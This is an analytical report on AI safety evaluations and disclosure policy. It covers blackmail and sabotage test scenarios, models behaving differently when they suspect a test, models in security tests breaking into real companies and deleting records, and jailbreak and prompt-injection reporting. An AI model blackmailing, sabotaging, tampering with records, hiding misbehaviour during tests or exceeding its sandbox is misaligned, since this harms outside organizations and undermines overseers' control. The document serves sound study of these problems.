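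Anthropic's post does not mention warning the other developers. Publishing the results did not expose a useful attack, since a user gains nothing by getting an email assistant to blackmail a fictional executive. iAfrica reported that Anthropic left OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, out of the main results because they misunderstood the prompts. In an adjusted version, o3 resorted to blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. With advance notice, OpenAI might have been able to tell Anthropic whether the adjustment was fair.

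Anthropic released its code, so OpenAI or anyone else could look for mistakes after publication. This is a good substitute for a developer's review, although any correction would come after the press had covered the findings.

### Were the scenarios too contrived?

Anthropic largely conceded the objection that the researchers had written a story in which blackmail was the natural next step. It had closed off the model's alternatives by making the board unreachable and implying that honest persuasion had failed. It also acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown close together might have suggested to the model that it was meant to use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

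In a third scenario, the model could let the executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Anthropic called only this scenario "extremely contrived." It also wrote that it knew of no such behavior in real use.

In response to the objection, it argued that realism might make the results worse. Researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment, and ran the blackmail scenario 500 times. The model used blackmail in 59 of the about 107 runs where it stated that the situation was real (55.1%), and in 21 of the 324 runs where it stated that it was in a test (6.5%).

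The gap is far too large to be chance, but the researchers did not control whether the model wrote that the situation was real. Whatever led it to write that could also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

Researchers later avoided this problem by suppressing the internal activity that represents Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment, in which the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The result supports Anthropic's claim that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can hide bad behavior, though the effect was much smaller than the gap in 2025.

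None of this answers the objection about missing alternatives, because an assistant that believes its situation is real may still write to the board if it can. The study shows that many models from early 2025 would choose blackmail under severe pressure, but it does not estimate how often this would happen in an office. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the 2025 rates are not a sound basis for choosing a model now.

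### A second deal that fell through

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement to test each other's models again. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

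A binding contract could have prevented a repeat of August 2025, when OpenAI's access depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own terms. But testers who only get access to models after release cannot warn anyone about problems beforehand.

OpenAI and Anthropic completed a voluntary exchange in 2025, but it did not create a lasting arrangement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a later deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed. Ehsan's conclusion that no voluntary agreement can escape this trap goes too far, since the same two companies had already completed one. The companies were still talking about safety in other ways, and in mid-September OpenAI said it was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

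### Comparisons with competitors in 2026

Researchers continued to test competitors' models without an exchange. Lynch and Hughes's study, a follow-up to *Agentic Misalignment* by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The researchers ran each main scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, the model worked on an AI experiment that it had objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so once. The other ten models never did. In another scenario, a company founder asked the model to help hide a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

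These results look good for Anthropic, but Lynch and colleagues warned against using them to rank models. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The researchers had also developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the fraud scenario largely against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A competing model might fail more often in a scenario they didn't write.

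In a third experiment, the researchers asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions, and told them that a truthful label would train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison was instead skewed against Claude, because every example involved a Claude model refusing on moral grounds that other Claude models were likely to share.

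Lynch and colleagues published the transcripts and called for fixed, shared tests that favor no developer. Such tests would reduce the bias in the search for scenarios, but they would have the same weakness as HarmBench and other public benchmarks.

Anthropic first reported its 2025 blackmail finding in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. That finding concerned only Claude, and the comparison with competitors' models came a month later in a separate study. OpenAI also publishes results for its own models on a safety evaluations page when it releases them. The exchange was unusual because it put a competitor's results beside a company's own.

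Such comparisons have become easier since Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model plays the user and probes another for bad behavior. Anthropic published a second version in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios and new comparisons between models. A developer can now run the same audit on its own model and a rival's before a launch. Readers need to know which model the developer used to refine the scenarios, because a company will know how to get the best results from its own product.

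### What consent buys and what it costs

The agreement gave each company less additional access than readers might expect from the word "joint". OpenAI tested Claude through the public API, and Anthropic's June study had already covered 16 models. The main benefit was that both companies relaxed some safeguards, so each could see how the other's models behaved without them. The agreement also allowed each company to look for weaknesses in the other's models, which the other might otherwise have considered a breach of its terms.

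A developer can also supply context about its own models, such as which instructions they expect and when a failure comes from a badly formatted prompt. OpenAI noted that the system message in one of its tests did not quite match the way Claude separates messages. Anthropic could have caught such problems before publication. But OpenAI credits its own staff in its report with finding the grading errors, so the clearest correction in the exchange came from careful reading rather than from Anthropic's review.

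Because each company has power over the other's access to its models, each may soften its criticism of the other. The reports contain little sign of this. Anthropic published serious misuse findings about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI published Claude's 70% refusal rate. OpenAI did present Anthropic's criticism as "validation" of its research priorities, a generous interpretation given that Anthropic had reported that OpenAI's models helped with requests about weapons. It would have been easier to rule out softened criticism if the companies had published the terms of review.

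The agreement also limited what the companies tested. They examined the behavior of models on sale, and their reports did not cover the companies' own security. The exchange would not have included a finding like Wiz's discovery of DeepSeek's open database, or Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, whose developer was not part of the agreement.

Small developers have less to offer in a testing exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic each had popular models and safety researchers, so each could offer something the other wanted. A startup with one model and no safety researchers would have trouble arranging an exchange, and its customers would learn nothing about its model from an exchange between two larger companies.

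Other people can still test those models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared models from several families on a five-point scale. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 1.74 points higher than the worst, and closed models scored 0.65 points higher on average than open ones. The paper also found that models in every family were weak against deliberate attacks, which an exchange between two companies could not have established.

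OpenAI suggested that independent evaluators, including government institutes in the US and Britain, could help standardize such tests. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that in the fall of 2026 both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators, though there were doubts about how independent those evaluators are.

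## One testing firm and incidents at four AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic also hire outside firms to test their models, and one firm may work for several competitors at once. Irregular, the Israeli startup that tested GLM-5.3, had OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as clients in 2026. A fault in its test environment led models from all four companies to break into the systems of real organizations. The companies announced the break-ins separately over 50 days, and Irregular confirmed that the fault had affected all four only after Google made the last announcement.

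### An open connection and a real company's name

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the model could do for an attacker. This is safe only if the model cannot reach anyone else's computers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines Claude used had a live connection.

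In one challenge, Irregular had also given its fictional target company a name that matched a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the domain was obscure and staff missed the match. In most runs, the models attacked the simulated company as intended, but in a few they found the real company online and attacked it.

Two other cases from the same summer did not involve Irregular. In one, OpenAI's models escaped from one of the company's own test environments and broke into Hugging Face. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them misused it. Huxiu's *谷歌承认Gemini在安全测试中自主入侵三家企业* (2026) wrongly blamed Irregular for the Hugging Face breach.

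### Fifty days of announcements

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular told the four developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic's dates, however, show that the first warning went from a client to Irregular.

- **July 23 and 24:** Prompted by the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had found three break-ins by the second.
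- **July 27:** Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organizations.
- **July 29:** Irregular notified OpenAI. Google heard at the end of the month, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).
- **July 30:** Anthropic published its findings and named Irregular.
- **August 4:** OpenAI (2026) published its own account.
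- **August 5:** Meta's spokesperson gave CNN a short statement, which Willison quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).
- **August 7:** Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the fault had affected any other clients.
- **August 14:** Irregular published its account.
- **September 9:** Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January.
- **September 18:** Google confirmed three break-ins from May, which The Wall Street Journal had been asking about.

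Anthropic gave OpenAI one day's notice before publicly identifying whose test environment had failed. By then, Anthropic had spent a week reviewing its own records. Anthropic also waited from Friday to Monday to tell Irregular, which may have kept running the faulty test for other clients over the weekend. No company has reported that a break-in occurred on those days.

### How the companies described it

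| Statement | What the company called the event | Whom it named | What it said of the affected organizations | Evidence it released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 30 | Mainly an operational failure | Irregular | Three; it had reached two | Number of runs searched, models involved, an account of each break-in |
| OpenAI, August 4 | An incident due to a misconfiguration | Irregular, and "other labs" without names | One website; notice given | A written summary |
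| Meta, August 5 | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | Irregular, and other companies without names | One, unnamed | A spokesperson's statement |
| Anthropic, September 9 | Misaligned behavior by its models | An "evaluation partner" | Notice given to all | One transcript and the results of new experiments |
| Google, September 18 | Access to sites the model thought were part of the test | A "training partner" | Three; notice given to all | An executive's statement |

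OpenAI was the first to say publicly that the fault had affected several of Irregular's clients. It wrote that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving other labs in the same test environment, and it left those labs to identify themselves. OpenAI did not name its own model, although the same post named the one involved in the British case.

Anthropic released the most evidence and was the only company to correct itself. In July, it had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The researchers had rerun parts of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. When they edited the record to make it clearer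 that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows. In the September report, it also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at one company. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate with access to its transcripts and employees.

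Google disclosed much less. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had stopped each time it realized it had accessed a real company, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Huxiu reported that Google considered this behavior appropriate and compared the case to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because Google has not said that the three companies had invited attacks.

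Three stops out of three also provide only limited reassurance. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true stopping rate extends down to 0.025^(1/3), or about 29%. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped after recognizing a real target, and Anthropic took some comfort from this in July. But when its researchers reran the episode from different points, the model usually kept attacking.

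The companies also disagreed about who was at fault. Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" and said that either side could have caught the problem by checking the connection or reading the logs. A source cited in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on how to run such tests, which typically allow internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. If the source is right, each client shared responsibility for making sure the test matched what it had told its model.

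### Irregular's explanation

Irregular wrote in August that all the public disclosures concerned the same issue, which came from a single test scenario, and that it had fixed the issue before July 30. It said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot in logs full of legitimate simulated attacks. It had switched off the affected test, made sure the affected parties were notified, and begun a white paper on safer testing. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had also cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

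The phrase "single test scenario" fits the duplicated company name, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one, 15 real systems ran software that Claude had uploaded. In another, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. These incidents had the open connection in common. The rate is also hard to interpret because Irregular did not give the total number of simulations. At 1 in 10,000, a program of 50,000 runs would produce about five incidents.

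Irregular added that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific model. This is plausible for capabilities, since the real company had poor security and the models used basic techniques, but it is wrong about behavior. In Anthropic's simulated version of one challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Irregular's own chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in The New York Times' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* that the models had compounded the error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

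The most misleading part of the post was Irregular's claim that, before publishing, it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment for another five weeks, although Irregular later said it had notified every relevant lab in July. Anyone who took the claim literally would have concluded that no fourth company was involved. Elsewhere, the post accurately referred to "some of the relevant parties". Perhaps Google had said it did not plan to comment, and Irregular counted only the clients that planned to.

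A week earlier, Martin (2026) had asked directly about other clients for *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details". That answer withheld the same fact but didn't suggest anything false. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, repeated a complaint that Irregular's report was "marketing spin".

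### A tester with four competing clients

Irregular had good reasons to protect its clients' confidentiality. Developers give it unreleased models with safeguards switched off, and they would probably share less with a tester that might announce their failures. The research lab Transluce makes an exception for binding agreements in its disclosure policy. Irregular has not published its contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it was free to say.

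Irregular also had to be fair to clients that compete with one another. If it had announced on July 30 that several clients were affected, reporters would have questioned every company known to use it, including any unaffected ones. But saying nothing favored the clients that waited to disclose. For five days, Anthropic appeared to be the only company with the problem, and Google stayed out of the August coverage. When a testing firm waits for every client to disclose, the slowest client determines when the public learns the full extent of the problem.

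The public needed that picture to understand what had gone wrong. As Constantin points out, four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what AI can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a supplier management problem. (Anthropic's September findings suggest that both played a part.) In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking whether Meta's own containment and its process for approving weaker safeguards were adequate. Those were reasonable questions for Meta, but lawmakers also had reason to ask why four leading developers depended on the same company, which had only 35 employees according to Huxiu.

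Google's delay probably did only modest harm. Three companies had named Irregular by August 5, so other developers knew enough to check their own tests. Google says it made sure the three hacked companies knew, and Huxiu reported that it also told federal regulators. According to The Irish Times, Google did not think the break-ins required public disclosure. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) exaggerated in its headline by saying Google had kept the break-ins quiet "for months", since Google had known about them for about seven weeks.

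Seven weeks is also shorter than the 90 days Project Zero allows for a repair, but Irregular said it had finished this repair before the first announcement. The affected organizations might still have needed time after that to secure their systems, which was a reason to withhold their names but not the number of AI companies involved.

Irregular could have published a short statement in July saying that a fault in its own environment had affected several clients' models, that it had fixed the fault, and that it would not name the clients. This would have disclosed its mistake without revealing anything about a particular model. Giving the exact number of affected clients would have been more delicate, especially after three companies had come forward, because few large developers remained.

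It is safest to agree on disclosure terms before testing starts. A contract could let the tester disclose its own faults and the number of clients affected after a fixed period, with one date for everyone. Irregular had to protect its own reputation as well as its clients' secrets, so it was badly placed to decide alone how much to reveal. A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC, which doesn't depend on any of the companies for business, could set the date. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside testers to meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Irregular has promised its clients a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup.

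### IBM as a commentator

IBM had no part in the tests and did not claim to have discovered anything itself, but its staff discussed the tests on the company's podcast in August. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* quotes Bri Kopecki, who helps customers use IBM's AI products, as saying, "This is not evil AI." Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, gave useful context when he complained that much of the coverage had overlooked the tests' unusual conditions, in which researchers gave the models offensive goals and reduced their safeguards.

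The article then used the incidents to advise IBM's customers to define where an agent can act and when it should stop. It cited IBM's estimate that malicious breaches involving AI cost an average of $6 million, which has little to do with accidents during testing. It ended with links to IBM's security products but did not mention that IBM had joined OpenAI's cybersecurity partner program two months earlier. It also presented the Claude model that stopped on its own as a sign of a possible safeguard. A month later, Anthropic reported that the stop may have been luck.

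## What the written disclosure policies cover and how long they wait

Several disputes in earlier cases were about how much warning a finder owed the developer, or about what counted as a flaw. Companies write disclosure policies to settle both questions in advance. Most of these policies cover which flaws outsiders should report to the developer and where to send the reports. A few companies also publish rules for reporting the flaws they find in other people's products. Hardly any of these documents clearly covers jailbreaks in a competitor's model.

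### How many AI companies take reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and tracked the policies they found up to August 2025. They took the company names from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they searched the main bug bounty sites, the web, and security.txt files, in which websites list contacts for security reports.

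About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Another 21 companies gave little more than an email address. The researchers could find no reporting channel for the remaining 96 (36%). Anyone who finds a flaw in one of those companies' products has to guess where to report it, much as Wiz did with DeepSeek's database.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI-specific flaws anywhere in their policies. Companies that make their own models did better, at 48%. Piao, Li and Woods sorted all 264 into three profiles:

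- **Proactive (46 companies):** These acknowledge AI flaws and say how to report them. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115 companies):** These have a way to report flaws but have not updated their own policies for AI. Silence is not always refusal. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI rules but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.
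- **Restrictive (103 companies):** These are the 96 with no channel and seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI.

The study's counts are slightly inconsistent. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53 companies that mention AI, five more than the study's total of 48. The difference is too small to affect the main finding that most AI companies had no written guidance for someone who finds a flaw in their model.

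According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, a new European standard requires organizations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear disclosure policy. The standard is voluntary, but HackerOne expects it to influence regulators and buyers. HackerOne runs disclosure programs commercially, so it would gain customers if the standard were widely adopted.

### Which flaws are in scope

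The researchers also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. The figures for six types are below. Model extraction means copying a model, for instance by collecting enough of its answers.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
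| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages can mislead because they leave out every company that did not mention the flaw. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 companies out of 14, or less than 4% of the whole sample. Three companies, about 1% of the sample, accepted jailbreaks. If one of the eight that excluded jailbreaks accepted them instead, the share would rise from 27% to 36%. The study's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, which is the one acceptance divided by the six exclusions rather than by all seven policies that mention it.

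The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures. Companies accepted 91% of the flaws they described by the damage to the system, such as one customer reading another's data, but were much less willing to accept flaws described by what the model says. This gives finders a practical reason to report the consequence first. Brave's attack on Comet used prompt injection to steal a login code, and a developer would find it much harder to call the theft out of scope than the injection.

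Whether a policy covers a finding can depend on how the finding is labeled. According to the study, Brave's own policy did not accept "AI misuse" or "issues with models" as valid vulnerabilities. Brave has since offered double rewards for security flaws in its browsing agent, so it would presumably accept an attack like the one it demonstrated on Comet.

### "Inherent to product features"

The study takes its title from Google, which wrote that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" and directed such reports to a separate program. For example, a tool that can write a persuasive email can also write a persuasive scam, and no fix removes only the second ability. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model are not "standalone vulnerabilities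 that can be fixed directly".

Piao, Li and Woods compare this with spell-checking, since nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to prevent its use on abusive letters. In their sample, the most common reasons for excluding AI flaws were that the finder could show no measurable security impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies complained that they could not consistently reproduce outsiders' results. A finder can address this by reporting a success rate, but few of the published jailbreak reports have done so.

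The argument is a fair reason not to pay a bounty for every rude answer, but a weaker one for not wanting the report, since a developer can block a particular jailbreak even if it cannot prevent the next one. The point about the user's own session also fails when the harm is to someone else, such as the target of a cyberattack that the model helped plan. Anthropic has partly accepted this by paying for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request.

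Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation in model outputs made up 41% of the incidents involving the studied companies in a public database, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports about these problems. The 41% figure is probably too high because the database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists can see an offensive answer more easily than a theft of data.

### Where a jailbreak report goes

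Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to its user safety team. For flaws the policy covers, the company promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules. It doesn't say whether either promise applies to someone who emails a jailbreak. OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its policy on assigning CVE numbers and directs reports of them to "dedicated channels".

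Anthropic's policy is unusually helpful about flaws that affect several companies. Anthropic asks the finder to report the flaw separately to each affected organization and promises never to restrict disclosures about other companies' services. Finders may not have that freedom in Anthropic's paid program for biological and chemical jailbreaks, which uses nondisclosure agreements.

### How OpenAI reports flaws to others

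OpenAI and Anthropic now find so many flaws in other people's software that they have written rules for reporting them. OpenAI announced its rules in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), saying it expected the practice to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. In the September version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI promises to have a security engineer check each finding before reporting it privately. It usually publishes only with the explicit consent of the developer or an open-source project's maintainers.

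OpenAI says it does "not commit to strict publication timelines". It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the developer cannot be reached or has not acted with "appropriate diligence", if the law requires it, or if disclosure is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also take the matter to CISA or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and it reserves the right to depart from any part of this policy.

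This resembles Microsoft's position in 2010, when it wanted finders to wait for a fix unless attacks had begun or the developer was not responding. It suits small projects, whose volunteers may need months to fix a flaw. But a large developer could delay publication for a long time by continuing to respond without fixing the flaw, and there would be no deadline for telling users about it.

### Anthropic's cut from 90 days to 30

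On November 16, 2026, Anthropic announced that it will publish flaws of high or critical severity 30 days after reporting them and all others after 45 days, down from 90 days for both (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The change applies to reports sent on or after January 1, 2027, and earlier reports keep their old deadlines.

Anthropic gave two reasons. AI can help write fixes, so developers should need less time, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic said it was seeing this happen more often but gave no figure.

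The full rules are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. They contain several ways to lengthen or shorten the wait:

- A developer that is making progress can ask for 14 more days.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more.
- If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try an outside coordinator. It used to wait 30.
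- Once a patch is out, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details, so that people have time to install it. It used to wait 45.

Anthropic will also negotiate separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanning service, OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings.

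When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about how serious a flaw is, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view. This gives maintainers an incentive to underrate flaws, because rating a serious flaw as medium gets them 15 extra days to fix it.

### The debate over shorter windows

Three days before Anthropic's announcement, Google's Project Zero had also decided to shorten its window, but gradually. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. The wait will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Google also abolished the grace period it had introduced after a 2015 dispute in which it refused to give Microsoft two extra days.

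| Policy | Longest normal wait | After a patch comes out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No limit | No fixed delay |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Full details usually follow 30 days later |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | No extra delay |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No fixed delay |

Google and Anthropic agree that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaws as researchers, but they disagree about whether to delay publishing the details after a patch. Anthropic waits a month so that users can install the patch. Google's Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so the extra month only creates "a false sense of secrecy". If she is right, the delay protects few people and keeps useful information from defenders.

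Anthropic waits less time before disclosing serious flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines because severity affects how much damage an attack does, not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. Anthropic's rule still makes sense if the purpose is to make developers fix the worst flaws first.

The developers that Google consulted had three objections to a sudden cut:

- Google would be publishing flaws while developers were still learning to work faster, which would hand attackers working targets.
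- Developers might hurry to fix whatever Google had reported and neglect worse flaws from finders with looser deadlines.
- Developers that could not possibly meet the deadline might stop trying.

Google accepted enough of this to spread the change over 14 months.

To illustrate the first objection, suppose there is a 0.5% chance each day (an invented rate) that an attacker independently finds a flaw. Over *T* days the chance is 1 − 0.995ᵀ, or about 36% for 90 days and 14% for 30. If a 30-day deadline gets the fix out in 30 days, users are safer. If the developer still needs 60 days, there is a 26% chance under the 90-day deadline that an attacker finds the flaw before the fix. Under the 30-day deadline, every attacker can read about the flaw for a month before the fix arrives. The case for 30 days therefore depends on whether the shorter deadline makes developers fix flaws faster.

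By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. This percentage is not a fair estimate of how many flaws get fixed within 90 days, because the total includes recent reports and Anthropic may not know about every patch. But it does suggest that many maintainers have more reports than they can handle. VulnCheck, a security company, wrote in June that open-source projects and companies' security teams were "being overwhelmed".

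VulnCheck also noted that 168 of Anthropic's findings would reach the 90-day limit within a month, and called this a test of whether Anthropic would follow its policy. By November, Anthropic had not fully followed it. The company admitted that some serious flaws were still unpublished after the deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. This was probably kind to the maintainers and their users, but a company that has had trouble enforcing a 90-day deadline will find it harder to enforce a 30-day one.

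To reduce the burden on maintainers, Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can, agrees on a pace with them before sending a large batch of reports, and offers some of them free use of Claude. These measures may help users more than the deadline does, since a volunteer who receives a tested patch has much less left to do.

### The PHP flaws and OpenAI's staged plan

A 2026 case supports Anthropic's claim about rediscovery. In August, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Wiz independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI then led a secret two-month effort to prepare fixes and protections.

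Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the secrecy almost held but the process broke down at disclosure. Companies around the world rushed to patch on October 21, and many sites had already gone offline as a precaution. An attacker could have used the flaws to run code on a vulnerable site.

OpenAI drew a five-stage plan from the experience, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes as follows:

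1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. A few organizations that can protect many others, such as hosting companies, get a head start.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the fix and the plans for disclosure are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install it.

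The maintainers decide which organizations to tell about a flaw early by considering how many people each one protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep the flaw secret. They reconsider the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it, or work on the fix stalls.

The plan again sets no number of days, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long the window should be. PHP's fix took about twice as long as Anthropic's new limit for serious flaws, though Anthropic could have extended the deadline for such a complicated repair. Wiz's independent discovery is a reason to hurry, but so many websites are involved that there is also reason not to publish before the fix is ready. OpenAI's plan at least accounts for both concerns, whereas a fixed deadline mostly addresses the need to hurry.

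### Do these policies reach a competitor's model?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their disclosure rules for ordinary flaws in other parties' software, such as a bug in a web server. The terms are a poor fit for a jailbreak in a rival's chatbot.

OpenAI's policy covers "open-source and commercial software", including products its staff use at work. Claude Code is commercial software, so the policy would probably cover a bug in it that let strangers run commands. The policy is less likely to cover a jailbreak of Claude, because OpenAI does not treat jailbreaks of its own models as ordinary security vulnerabilities.

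Anthropic's policy applies to closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorization to test it. OpenAI agreed to the 2025 exchange of tests, but Anthropic would not ordinarily have permission to attack GPT-6. An open-weight model is closer to open-source software, but the policy covers maintainers, patches and users who install updates, none of which helps with copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When GLM-5.3 found flaws in a browser during Anthropic's work on the model, Anthropic reported them to the browser's maker, as its policy on software would require, but the weakness of GLM-5.3's own safeguards appeared in a public article.

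A company can have a detailed disclosure policy but no written rule for the kind of report that IBM, Microsoft and Cisco published.

### Transluce's policy for AI flaws

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that tests AI systems, has written a policy specifically for flaws in models. Version 1.0 of the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* took effect in August 2026. The policy separates security vulnerabilities from what Transluce calls behavioral flaws.

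To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must meet three conditions. People must widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users must be able to do concrete harm with it in the near term, and a specific technical fix must be feasible. Ordinary software bugs usually qualify, as do a small number of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, including universal jailbreaks and those that unlock serious help with hacking or biological weapons.

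For these, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort. If Transluce reasonably believes that the vulnerability also affects other companies' systems, it "may also" tell those companies and any platforms that host the affected models. This doesn't commit Transluce to telling them, but OpenAI and Anthropic say less about jailbreaks that work on several models.

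Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about behavioral flaws, which include flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. An attacker would gain almost nothing from a report that a chatbot encourages delusions, but parents and patients could use it immediately to choose another product, so a 60-day wait would only keep it from them.

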